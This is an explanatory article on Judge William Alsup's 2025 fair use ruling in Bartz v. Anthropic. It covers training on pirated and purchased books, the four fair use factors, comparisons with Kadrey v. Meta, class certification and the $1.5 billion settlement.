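# Judge William Alsup's ruling on AI training and pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

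## The judge, the law of fair use and Anthropic's book collection, to early 2025

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a copyright lawsuit that three American authors brought in August 2024 against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites, bought and scanned millions more in print, and trained models on selections from both. On 23 June 2025 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, issued the first substantive ruling in the case, *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He ruled that the training was fair use, the defence in Section 107 of the US Copyright Act that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, for a different reason. He denied Anthropic's request for judgment on the pirated books and sent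 the matter to trial. He did not enter judgment for the authors because they had not asked for it. The piracy claim later became a class action, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

### Alsup and Oracle v. Google

Alsup was born in Jackson, Mississippi, in 1945. He earned a degree in mathematics at Mississippi State University, then degrees in law and public policy at Harvard, and clerked for Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas. He practised for many years at the San Francisco firm Morrison & Foerster before President Bill Clinton appointed him to the Northern District of California in 1999. He took senior status, a form of semi-retirement, in January 2021, and went inactive on 31 December 2025, six months after the Anthropic ruling.

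His best-known technology case before that was *Oracle v. Google*, which ended in the Supreme Court in 2021. *The Judge's Code*, a profile of Alsup for The Verge (Jeong, 2017), tells most of the story. Google wanted programmers who knew the Java language to be able to write for its Android phones. After licensing talks with Java's owner, Sun Microsystems, broke down, Google's engineers wrote their own version of Java's ready-made routines. They kept Sun's names for the routines and the way Sun had arranged them, so the command for finding a maximum, for example, was still java.lang.Math.max. Programmers call these names and their structure an application programming interface, or API. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google within months.

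In May 2012 a jury found that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright in the interface but could not agree on whether the copying was fair use, ADTmag (2012) reported. Alsup had reserved for himself the question of whether copyright protected the interface at all. He held that it did not in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Copyrightability of Certain Replicated Elements* (2012). Anyone may write a routine that does the same job, he wrote, "as long as the specific code written to implement a method is different" (quoted in Out-Law News, 2012). He limited the ruling to the 37 groups of Java routines in dispute and warned that it did not make every such interface free for anyone to use.

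The Federal Circuit reversed him in 2014. This appeals court specialises in patents, and it had the case because Oracle had also sued over patents. It reasoned that Oracle's choice of names was protectable because Google could have picked others. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and the case went back to Alsup for a second trial, this time on fair use. In May 2016 the jury found for Google. Alsup upheld the verdict as reasonable (Fortune, 2016), and Oracle appealed again. The Federal Circuit again sided with Oracle, holding that Google's use could not be fair as a matter of law. Observers expected Oracle to ask for more than $10 billion, according to McDermott's *SCOTUS Says 'Fair Use' in Google v. Oracle Copyright Battle*.

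The Supreme Court took the case and reversed in April 2021. The justices assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covers an interface, without deciding whether it does (Fed Circuit Blog, *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc*). According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021), Google's copying of roughly 11,500 lines was fair use because those lines let programmers apply their existing skills in a new and transformative program. Google therefore won on the ground that Alsup's second jury had chosen, while his own 2012 ruling stayed overturned.

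Alsup did not learn Java for the first trial, or not to any depth, though it is often said that he did. Tan, for example, writes in *Judge in Oracle v. Google Case Learns Code* that he "even learned Java" for the case. The story goes back to a hearing about rangeCheck, nine lines of code that were the only literal copying Oracle had found among 15 million lines. Oracle's lawyer was emphasizing those nine lines, and Alsup replied that he had known nothing of Java before the trial but had written blocks of code like rangeCheck "a hundred times or more" in other languages. He programmed in BASIC, and told Jeong that QuickBASIC, Microsoft's old version of it, was "the only language I really know". He had taught himself from the manual that came with his first computer in 1985, and had gone on to write a bridge game for his wife and a program that predicts how shortwave radio signals will travel.

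### The tutorials

Alsup showed the same amateur's confidence in *Waymo v. Uber*, which reached him in 2017. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, accused Uber of stealing its trade secrets in lidar, which uses lasers to map a car's surroundings. Alsup asked each side to name a book or treatise on lidar for him to read, and told them in a written order that he already understood lenses and focal lengths. He also ordered a tutorial, in which lawyers for both sides explain the technology to the judge. In 2020 he sentenced Anthony Levandowski, the engineer at the centre of the dispute, to 18 months in prison for trade secret theft.

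Alsup regularly held tutorials. He told Jeong that he enjoyed them but suspected he often understood the technology better than the lawyers did. In an earlier patent case about electronic bridge tolls, both sides had agreed on how to read the patent's technical terms. Alsup read the patent himself, decided that their reading made no sense, and rejected it.

He held a technology tutorial in the Anthropic case too. The docket on Justia's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024) shows that he raised it with the lawyers at their first conference, on 10 October 2024, and the session took place on 30 January 2025. Justin Nelson, who presented for the authors, explained how a large language model, the kind of program that underlies Claude, learns from text. In *Technology Tutorial*, Nelson (2025) used the opening sentence of *The Feather Thief*, by his client Kirk Wallace Johnson. Software splits the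 sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number. Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with related words near one another. The model adjusts these positions for context and estimates how likely each possible next word is. During training, software compares the prediction with the word the author wrote, corrects the model slightly, and repeats this millions of times.

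Nelson used his slides to advocate as well as explain. One slide renamed artificial intelligence "Human Imitation", and in the last part he argued that books are especially good training material because editors have worked on them and they sustain an argument or a story for hundreds of pages. In a statement to the Daily Journal's *Authors v Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic described the same process as deriving "facts, patterns and relationships" from a large amount of information to make new material. Neither side seems to have disputed how the process works, but they disagreed over what to call it, and the first of the legal factors Alsup had to apply depends heavily on that description.

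### Fair use, for a reader with no law

Copyright gives an author, or whoever the author has passed the rights to, control over several acts. The ones that matter here are making copies, making adaptations and distributing copies. Someone who copies a whole book without permission has infringed unless a defence applies. For fair use, Section 107 tells the judge to consider four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. The main question is whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original work.
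2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets more protection than a factual work, and an unpublished manuscript more than a published book.
3. The amount copied, and how substantial a part of the work it is. Courts measure this against the purpose, so copying an entire work can be acceptable if the purpose requires all of it.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. A copy that takes the place of a sale counts heavily against the copier.

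No single factor is decisive, and the judge weighs them together in light of copyright's purpose. Two older cases that Alsup relied on show what "transformative" means. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, Google had copied photographs and shrunk them to thumbnails that pointed users of its search engine to the originals. In the Google Books litigation, it had scanned entire library books so that people could search for information about them. The appeals courts found both uses transformative because the copies served a different purpose from the originals.

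The Supreme Court said in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, that one copy may serve several uses and that each use needs its own justification. It also told judges to look at what the copier did with the work and to give little weight to what the copier intended. Anthropic said it had copied the books for one purpose, training. The authors said it had at least two purposes, training and building a library.

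Knowingly copying from a stolen source raises the question of whether bad faith counts against fair use. In 1985 the Supreme Court wrote that fair use "presupposes good faith and fair dealing", but in *Oracle*, in 2021, it expressed scepticism that bad faith has any role. Alsup cited the *Oracle* passage in a footnote to the fair use order. Anthropic accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that it had acted in bad faith, but Alsup did not rest his decision on that. Bad faith could still matter later, in deciding how much an infringer must pay.

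Anthropic had also tried to use *Oracle* in its own defense, suggesting that Google too had started from ill-gotten copies and had still won. Alsup, who had tried that case twice, called this a "misleading characterization." He said everyone had agreed that Google was free to use the Java language and that Google's more than six thousand routines were its own work. He quoted his 2012 opinion in support. The Federal Circuit had rejected that opinion's legal conclusions, but he could still use its account of the facts.

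*Oracle* also helped establish that fair use is a question of law for the judge, though it may depend on facts that a jury has to find, and that the copier bears the burden of proof. Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can make when the facts that matter are undisputed or when he reads them in favour of the party opposing the request. So Alsup took the authors' version of disputed facts as true and held gaps in the record against Anthropic. The following account of Anthropic's book collection comes largely from his order and is based on internal documents and testimony, but no jury tested it.

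Authors could seek statutory damages, which are set by law for each infringed work, without proving what they had lost. These damages normally start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Even at the minimum, damages for a million works would total $750 million, and Anthropic had downloaded several million files.

### Seven million pirated copies

Anthropic's founders set up the company in January 2021. That month or the next, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. Anthropic could have bought books from many places, but it preferred to avoid what chief executive Dario Amodei, quoted in Alsup's order, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

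In June 2021 Mann turned to Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library (an online collection of unauthorised book copies) far larger than Books3. He downloaded at least five million copies with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users get pieces of a file from one another's computers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), which Alsup issued in July, says he set his program to pause if the disk filled up.

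In July 2022, Anthropic downloaded books from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), a copy of Z-Library, which was itself an expanded copy of LibGen. When Mann told colleagues that PiLiMi was ready to download, one answered "zlibrary my beloved". Because the two collections shared a source, Anthropic's engineers compared PiLiMi's seven million files with the five million they already had and downloaded only the two million or so that looked new.

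The total is more than seven million copies but fewer different books, because the engineers' comparison missed some duplicates. Anthropic got Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* from all three sources. Its own expert tested 82 popular titles and found between 65 and 78 of them in each collection. To estimate damages, Anthropic's lawyers used a figure of five million different works.

Anthropic put all these files in a central library, which staff called a "research library" or "generalized data area". Hundreds of engineers could search it and open the books. To train a model, they picked out sets of titles, copied them, and tried different mixtures to see which gave the best results. The library kept its own copies, separate from these training copies. Anthropic planned to "store everything forever", including books it had decided never to train on.

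At some point Anthropic became, for legal reasons, "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books, in the words of an internal document. It stopped, and its models got worse. Alsup's class certification order quotes staff discussing a "performance hit" and how to get back to "old-books quality", meaning the quality they had with the pirated books. Anthropic still kept the files. A spokesperson later told Tom's Guide, for *Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI*, that no model trained on LibGen or PiLiMi had ever gone on sale or earned revenue. This is compatible with Alsup's account. He wrote that Anthropic trained various models on parts of those collections, but he did not say which models customers ever used. The denial does not mention Books3.

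### Buying books and cutting them up

By then Anthropic had concluded that books were the cheapest way to build a first-rate model, so it needed another supply. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to large publishers about licences for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Another technology company soon obtained such a licence from a major publisher, and Alsup took this as a sign that Turvey might have got one too.

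He bought print books instead, and Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of volumes, often second-hand. Contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and machine-readable text. Anthropic bought all nine books at issue in the lawsuit, including the six it had already pirated.

In January 2026, months after the settlement, a judge unsealed more than 4,000 pages of documents from the case, which revealed that the operation was code-named Project Panama. In a planning document, staff described it as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and said they did not want outsiders to know about it. According to a Washington Post article excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026), Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars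 on the project within about a year. It often bought books in batches of tens of thousands, from dealers including Better World Books and the British company World of Books. Staff had also discussed approaching the New York Public Library or a "chronically underfunded" library, though nothing shows that they did.

The same papers describe work on an industrial scale. *Anthropic didn’t want us to know that they were destroying millions* reports that a request to scanning firms was for between 500,000 and two million books in six months. Novara Media's *AI Firms Are Buying up Old Books, Then Scanning and Destroying Them* reports that a hydraulic machine took off the spines. Some employees worried about how this would look. Anthropic told Tom's Guide that its programmes do not buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books. The unsealed papers made the scanning more embarrassing but hardly change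 the legal picture, because Alsup already knew in June 2025 that Anthropic had bought and destroyed the books.

### The complaint

The authors knew little of this when they sued on 19 August 2024. Bartz writes novels, while Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson write non-fiction. They alleged that Anthropic had collected copyrighted books without paying for even a first copy, and had then copied them again without a licence for training. They filed the suit as a proposed class action, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In December they added as plaintiffs the companies through which Bartz and Johnson market their work.

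The plaintiffs' initial evidence was public reporting that their books were in Books3. At the October conference, Alsup ordered their lawyers to show Anthropic the basis for that claim within the week. He also allowed them to question the company under oath immediately about whether the books were in its training data. Anthropic conceded that it had trained certain Claude models on portions of the Pile, a large open dataset that includes Books3. The Daily Journal reported that the tutorial in January 2025 was still mostly about the Pile. Books3 accounts for less than three per cent of the pirated copies that Alsup would count in June.

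Alsup's schedule gave the authors until 6 March 2025 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of others, and set a trial for 1 December. Anthropic had been planning a motion to dismiss the complaint, but instead asked to seek summary judgment on fair use early, before any ruling on the class. Alsup agreed. Anthropic would get a ruling on fair use while its opponents were still three authors and their companies, but it would have to win on the authors' version of the facts.

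## June 2025: why training on books and scanning purchased books were fair use

Alsup's order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California begins by separating Anthropic's uses of the books, as the Supreme Court's Warhol decision requires. He did not accept that Anthropic copied the books only for training, so he considered the downloads, the scans and the library separately from the training. He also drew on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1990s case about an oil company's researchers, in which the lawfulness of a copy of an article could depend on its use. Texaco lawfully kept scientific journals it had paid for in its central library. Its staff photocopied articles to keep at their desks, which infringed, and occasionally used copies in the laboratory, which might have been fair.

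Alsup sorted Anthropic's copies into three groups and applied the four factors to each.

| Factor | Training copies | Purchased books, scanned for the central library | Pirated books in the central library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | For fair use | Strongly for | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
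| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Summary judgment denied, trial to follow |

Engineers had also made copies from the library for purposes other than training. Alsup did not rule on those copies because Anthropic had disclosed too little about them.

### Four stages of copying, and what stayed in the model

Each book that Anthropic chose for training went through four stages. Engineers first copied the file from the library into a working set. Software then made a cleaned copy without headers, footers and page numbers. Next, it converted the cleaned text into tokens, reducing some words to simpler forms ("studying" became "study"), and copied the tokenised version repeatedly during training. Finally, according to the authors, the finished model contained a compressed copy of the book. Anthropic admitted that it had copied each work so many times that even estimating the number would be impractical.

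Because the motion was Anthropic's, Alsup had to read the evidence in the authors' favour, and he accepted their account of the last stage. One of their exhibits described the models as having memorised "A LOT, like A LOT", and he assumed that a trained model could have recited books almost word for word if asked. He still ruled for Anthropic on training. If training reasonably required copies inside the model, he wrote, those copies served the same transformative use as the other copies.

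Memorisation did not trouble Alsup because the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books. Users reached the model only through Claude, which included software that filtered their prompts and the model's outputs. Alsup compared these filters to the limits Google put on how much of a book its search users could see. He said the authors "would have a different case" if the outputs had infringed, and that they could still bring that case if it ever happened.

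So the holding depends on filters that nobody tested in this lawsuit. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report on AI training published about six weeks before the ruling, mentions a separate suit in which music publishers allege that Anthropic's models produce "identical or nearly identical copies" of their works and that users can easily get around the guardrails. Alsup's reasoning would not cover a case in which plaintiffs proved this. It probably would not cover a model released for download either, because users could run it without the filters.

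Meta, the owner of Facebook, does release its Llama models that way, and thirteen authors had sued it over them in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) on 25 June, two days after Alsup's order. Meta had trained Llama not to recite its sources, and neither side's expert could get it to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. Chhabria could therefore base his finding on tests of the model, whereas Alsup relied on what the authors had alleged.

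The authors had conceded that they were suing only over copying, not over the separate right to make adaptations. Alsup also did not decide whether that concession affected the tokenised copies or the copies inside the model, so another plaintiff could raise the point.

### "Spectacularly" transformative

Anthropic copied books to map statistical relationships between fragments of text, so that a model could take a new prompt and write a new reply. Alsup considered this purpose so different from reading, which is why people buy books, that he called the use transformative, "spectacularly so". He wrote that Anthropic's models trained on books "to turn a hard corner and create something different". He also called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". That comment came close to confusing two meanings of the word, because an invention can transform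 society even if the copying behind it is not transformative in the legal sense.

The authors argued that training Claude on books was like training a person on them, and that they should control this use too. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that readers may have to pay to get a book, but they don't pay again each time they reread it or remember it while writing something else. The authors also argued that Anthropic wanted their books for their creative expression. Alsup agreed that Anthropic had picked the books for "good writing" of the kind "an editor would approve of", but said that copyright does not cover methods and principles of composition. In his view, a person who memorised the modern classics and wrote in a blend of their styles would not infringe copyright.

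Finally, the plaintiffs argued that computers should not be free to do what people do, citing *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, the most awkward precedent for Anthropic. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, had rejected a fair use defence from ROSS, a company that used material from the legal research service Westlaw to train its own legal search tool. That decision was on appeal. Alsup distinguished the case because ROSS had used a tool for finding court opinions to build a competing tool for the same purpose, and Bibas had stressed twice that this was not generative AI. Alsup thought a closer parallel would be an AI that studied legal documents and then wrote new ones.

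The distinction holds up, but the case he cited in support is weaker. He wrote that another court had found fair use "on facts much like those" in *White v. West* (2014), where legal publishers had copied lawyers' briefs into searchable databases. Unlike language models, those databases did not generate text.

Chhabria also found AI training highly transformative. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years, and he gave this commercial purpose some weight, but not enough to change the result on this factor. Alsup did not discuss commercial motive for the training copies, although the statute mentions it and Anthropic was earning more than $1 billion a year from Claude. The U.S. Copyright Office was more guarded than either judge. It said training on a large and varied collection will "often" be transformative, but that this is a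 matter of degree. A music model that makes recordings for the same listeners as the originals would be "at best, modestly transformative". Claude does not fit neatly at either end of that scale, because it can both correct a reader's grammar and write a thriller.

### Copying entire books

The second factor, the nature of the work, weighed against Anthropic because the books were expressive and Anthropic had chosen them for that quality. As in most fair use cases, this factor did not decide the outcome.

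The third factor looked harder for Anthropic because it had copied every page. Alsup considered how much of each book the public could now read instead of buying it, which on the pleadings was none. He gave more credit to the authors' other argument, that Anthropic did not need their books. He accepted that it could have trained on other books or no books, though it would have had to spend more on staff writers, engineers and computing power. But the legal test is whether the copying was "reasonably necessary", not strictly necessary. Both sides agreed that a model needs billions of words. Even if books were only a small part of the training data, Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands of them, so he reasoned that using any one was about as reasonable as using another.

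That argument has the odd consequence that copying more books makes each copy easier to justify. Publishers had argued the opposite in comments to the Copyright Office, saying that no particular copy is justified because no particular book is necessary. Chhabria reached the same result as Alsup for a simpler reason, which was that a whole book trains a model better than half a book does. He added in a footnote that this would count against Meta on market harm, because a better-trained model is also better at writing books that compete with the originals.

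### The schoolchildren and the flood

The two judges disagreed outright about market harm. The plaintiffs argued that AI models would bring an explosion of competing books. Alsup assumed that they would, but wrote that this made no legal difference, because the plaintiffs could just as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would produce an explosion of competing works. He reasoned that copyright exists to encourage original writing and does not protect authors against competition. He cited *Sega v. Accolade*, a 1992 appeals decision that let a game company copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console.

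Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy" and no reason for "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis". He reasoned that one person with a language model can produce countless books with almost no effort, unlike a child who learns to write. Under his theory of market dilution, AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even when none of it copies theirs. He expected readers to still want Agatha Christie, but thought a flood of AI mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He considered news articles, gardening books and run-of-the-mill romance or spy novels more exposed than memoirs, which people buy because of who wrote them. He distinguished *Sega*, where the copier wanted only the functional parts of the code, because training on other people's creative expression makes language models write better.

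The Copyright Office had taken much the same view in May, though it acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory". It reasoned that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the AI was trained on. The Office's report does not bind courts, and neither judge cited it. It also came out during a political fight. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the Office released it the day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and the day before it reportedly fired the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Office.

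Law professors disagree. Matthew Sag, whose 2024 article Chhabria cites and rejects, argues that a model's output can cause the relevant kind of harm only if the output infringes. Mark Lemley, who has represented Meta in *Kadrey*, and Bryan Casey argued in 2021 that machines, like people, often copy expression only to learn the ideas in it, and that the law should usually allow this. In an article the Copyright Office quotes, Robert Brauneis replies that AI training "transcends the human limitations" on which copyright's rules rest. Benjamin Sobel points out that people cannot escape liability for copying just by showing that they learned from the copies.

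Sobel's point weakens the comparison with schoolchildren more than Chhabria's complaint about scale does. A child who reads a book makes no copy, so the teacher needs no fair use defence, whereas Anthropic needed one because it made copies at every stage. But Alsup's conclusion could survive without the comparison, because it rests on the proposition that a new book which takes no protected expression from an old one does it no harm that copyright recognises, however many readers it wins away. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys an AI romance in place of a human one has still substituted one for the other. He conceded that courts had rarely needed to worry about this when the competition was a single new work, but thought that millions of new works changed the question. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) reasonably described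 his theory as new.

Scale helped Meta elsewhere in the same opinion. Some professors had argued that training a model on a book has the same purpose as a person reading one. Chhabria disagreed, partly because a tool that anyone can use multiplies creative expression in a way that teaching individuals does not. He thought this capacity made the use transformative but also threatened the market.

Meta still won because the plaintiffs hardly argued dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion. One of their experts mentioned reports of AI-generated books flooding Amazon, but nobody showed that Llama could write such books, that these would compete with, say, Sarah Silverman's memoir, or that training on copyrighted books made the problem worse. Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales after the release of Llama 3. The Authors Guild (2025), which represents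 writers, said that Meta had won "only on technical grounds", but a lack of evidence on the most important factor is more than a technicality. Chhabria also said that in most cases training on copyrighted works without permission would probably be illegal. That statement was dictum, meaning his decision did not depend on it, and it binds no other court.

Better evidence that AI would produce large numbers of competing works might have won the case before Chhabria. It would not have changed Alsup's ruling, because he had already assumed this would happen and still found the training to be fair use.

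### No right to a market for training licences

The authors also argued that companies had begun to pay for permission to train on books, and that Anthropic's unpaid copying undercut that market. Anthropic answered that negotiating with so many owners would cost more than the licences were worth. Alsup found support for both accounts in the record and therefore assumed that a market could develop. But he held that the Copyright Act did not entitle the authors to exploit it. Chhabria agreed, and called the argument a clear loser.

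Taken alone, Alsup's holding sounds circular. The authors cannot claim licence fees because the training is fair use, and the training is fair use partly because they have lost nothing they can claim. But the authors' argument is circular too. Anthropic owed them a fee only if it needed their permission, and it needed their permission only if the training was not fair use. Nobody who relies on fair use has paid for a licence, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner every time.

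The best way to avoid circular reasoning about licence fees is to settle the purpose of the use first, without considering fees. If the use is transformative, the judge then disregards lost fees for that use and looks for other harm, such as lost sales of the book. Chhabria stated roughly this rule, with support from appeals court decisions. Alsup gave a less complete justification. He distinguished *Texaco*, where lost licence fees did count, on the ground that the law reserved that use to the copyright owner, but the parties in *Bartz* were disputing whether the law reserved this use too.

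The rule still depends heavily on what counts as "transformative". The U.S. Copyright Office instead asked, as the appeals court did in *Texaco*, whether a licensing market is "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It said that unlicensed training should count against AI companies where licences are available to meet their needs. It cited press reports that the picture agency Shutterstock had earned $104 million from AI licensing in a year and that the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million. This approach accounts for the actual licensing market, but *Texaco* was about photocopies that served the same purpose as the originals, so the case does not show that licence fees should count when the purpose is very different.

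Chhabria thought authors might end up with licences anyway. If they could prove dilution, AI companies would have to pay for permission or do without the books. He called the idea that this would stop the technology "nonsense".

### One digital copy for one paper copy

Anthropic argued that scanning its purchased books was transformative because it was a step in training. Alsup rejected this argument because the books also went into a permanent library with other possible uses. He upheld the scanning on narrower grounds. Anthropic had bought each print copy and was entitled to keep or dispose of it. It destroyed the print copy and replaced it with one digital file, which took up less space and was searchable. There was no evidence that anyone outside the company had received the file. The format change, as he called it, therefore did not increase the number of copies in Anthropic's library,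 and he treated each file as if it were the purchased book.

Alsup checked the scanning against the copyright owner's main rights. Anthropic had reproduced the books, but each copy entirely replaced the original. It had made no adaptation, because it added and removed no content, and it had distributed nothing. Alsup assumed that the authors lost some sales because Anthropic would otherwise have bought digital editions, but he held that copyright gives authors no right to charge more for one format than another. If copies ever leaked from Anthropic's library, the authors could sue over those copies.

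The strongest objection is that changing a work's format is not transformative at all. The Copyright Office takes this view, citing among other cases *Capitol Records v. ReDigi*, a 2018 appeals decision that Alsup did not mention. ReDigi ran a market for second-hand music files. Its software erased the seller's file as it made the new one, so there too one copy replaced another, but ReDigi still lost. Alsup relied in part on a hypothetical in *Texaco*, which suggested that copying a purchased article onto microfilm to save space "might" be transformative. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote that remark, later wrote the *ReDigi* decision.

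Anthropic's scanning can be distinguished from ReDigi's copying, though, because ReDigi copied files to sell them in competition with the record companies. Leval also noted that ReDigi was not delivering music in a more convenient form to someone already entitled to it. Anthropic did something close to that when it scanned books it had paid for, for its own use. The holding looks sound on those facts, but it would not protect a company that kept the paper copies or shared the scans.

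### Did the training ruling cover pirated books?

Many summaries say that Alsup approved training only on books that Anthropic had acquired lawfully. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the ruling concerns "lawfully acquired books". IP Update uses a similar phrase and adds that the court rejected Anthropic's fair use defense for pirated copies used as training data. Others, including Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025), omit this limit. ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* uses Alsup's own phrase, "the books at issue".

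Alsup's ruling that training was fair use covered pirated books as well as purchased ones. He held that using "the books at issue" to train Claude and its precursors was fair use, and those books included six that Anthropic had pirated. His conclusion granted judgment, without qualification, that "the training use was a fair use". He also described Anthropic training models on portions of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi, and he did not separate the training copies by source when he analyzed them. He refused, however, to treat the pirated library copies as training copies, which Anthropic had requested so that the fairness of the training would excuse the downloads as well. Under the order, Anthropic could be liable for taking a book from a pirate library and keeping it, but not for the further copies it made of that book to train a model.

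## From the pirated library to a $1.5 billion settlement, June 2025 to late 2026

Alsup refused to treat Anthropic's pirated files as training copies because Anthropic had also used them to build a central library. It kept all of them there, including books it never trained on and books it had decided not to train on again. In his June 2025 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup held that pirating books for a research library, in case they proved useful "for one thing or another", was a separate use and was not transformative.

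The other factors also went against Anthropic. Alsup found that the downloads displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy", because a pirated novel in a company library serves the same purpose as a purchased one. Anthropic had set out to collect every book it could in case some proved useful, and for that purpose "almost any unauthorized copying would have been too much". Anthropic argued that the loss of one sale was too small to count. But the fourth factor requires a judge to consider what would happen if everyone could do the same, and Anthropic's own lawyer had said at the hearing that you "can't just bless yourself by saying I have a research purpose" and take any textbook you want, because that would destroy academic publishing.

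Alsup denied Anthropic summary judgment on the pirated copies and ordered a trial on them and the damages. News reports often describe this as a finding of liability, which strictly it was not, but his reasoning left the company very little to argue at that trial. He added that buying a book later would not absolve Anthropic of having stolen it, but might reduce the statutory damages.

### Anthropic's replies

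Anthropic's main argument was that every copy it made served one ultimate purpose, training. Alsup replied that, under the Supreme Court's Warhol decision, the question was what Anthropic had done with the pirated files, and it had put them in a library. He said that later using some of them to make training copies did not change that.

Anthropic also relied on two appeals decisions about intermediate copying, meaning copies that someone makes while developing a lawful product. One was *Sega v. Accolade*, which Alsup also cited on market harm. In the other, *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a software company copied Sony's PlayStation code to build a program that could run PlayStation games on a computer. Anthropic said the *Sega* court had considered only the final use. Alsup disagreed because Accolade, a game company, had bought its game cartridges and made its copies solely to find out what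 compatibility required. He wrote that *Sega* and *Sony* had removed an "artificial hurdle" for people making fair uses, but had not offered them an "artificial head start" by excusing the theft of the first copy.

The Google Books case was closer to Anthropic's because Google had also copied millions of whole books. But Google scanned books that libraries held lawfully, and it made each copy for a specific fair use. Google and the libraries also took great care to secure the scans, while Anthropic's library had no internal controls on who could open or copy the files.

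Anthropic's best reply was that the piracy had not obviously cost the authors a sale. It could have borrowed the books from a library, as Google did, or bought them second-hand, as it later did itself, and the authors would have received nothing either way. Alsup answered only that Anthropic had done neither and had stolen the books instead. That is a fair answer on liability, since breaking the law is not excused because a lawful route would have been cheap. It is less convincing on what the authors lost, and if the case had gone to trial, Anthropic could have used its reply to argue for low damages.

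### Pirated books that a company uses once and deletes

Alsup also wrote that pirating books available for sale is "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the copier immediately uses the files for a transformative purpose and then discards them. In the next sentence he said he did not have to decide the case on that rule because Anthropic had kept its files, so the remark is dictum. The holding covers a company that builds a lasting library from pirated books, but not one that downloads them, trains a model and deletes them.

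Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria took a different view of downloading. He accepted that downloading a book and training on it are separate acts of copying, but he judged the download by its ultimate purpose. Meta had downloaded books to train Llama, and because the training was transformative, the downloading was too. In his view, calling the downloads piracy did not settle whether they were fair use, because fair use determines whether the copying was unlawful in the first place. Using pirate libraries could still count against Meta if its downloads had helped sustain them, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of that. His ruling left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to other BitTorrent users while downloading.

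The two decisions are easier to reconcile than the judges' opinions, because Alsup was dealing with a general library and Chhabria with downloads that he regarded as a step in training. The judges disagree directly about a company that pirates books, trains on them and then deletes them, and on that question Alsup's reasoning is weaker. He doubted that anyone could show that pirating a book was "reasonably necessary" when they could have bought it. Yet when he approved the training, he stressed that "reasonably necessary" does not mean strictly necessary.

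### The class of July 2025

On 17 July 2025 Alsup certified a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi. This expanded the case from three authors and their companies, with nine books between them, to the owners of hundreds of thousands of works. The trial was due in December.

Anthropic had objected that working out which books it had downloaded and who owned them would be a nightmare. In his July order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Alsup pointed out that Anthropic already identified books for its own purposes. Its engineers needed to remove duplicates, because a model trained repeatedly on the same text tends to memorise it and perform worse. They also needed to check Claude's output against known books to stop it from reproducing them, and to know which books to buy when they stopped training on pirated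 ones.

The plaintiffs proposed to use the same methods. Along with the two collections, Anthropic had downloaded catalogues that listed many books by ISBN, the number that identifies a particular edition. Some entries had an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. With an ISBN, the lawyers could find the book's Copyright Office registration certificate, which lists its author and owner. To prove that a file contained the book, they could use hashing. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code, so the lawyers could identify a downloaded file by matching its code to that of a known copy. Software can also allow near matches, to catch copies that differ only in formatting.

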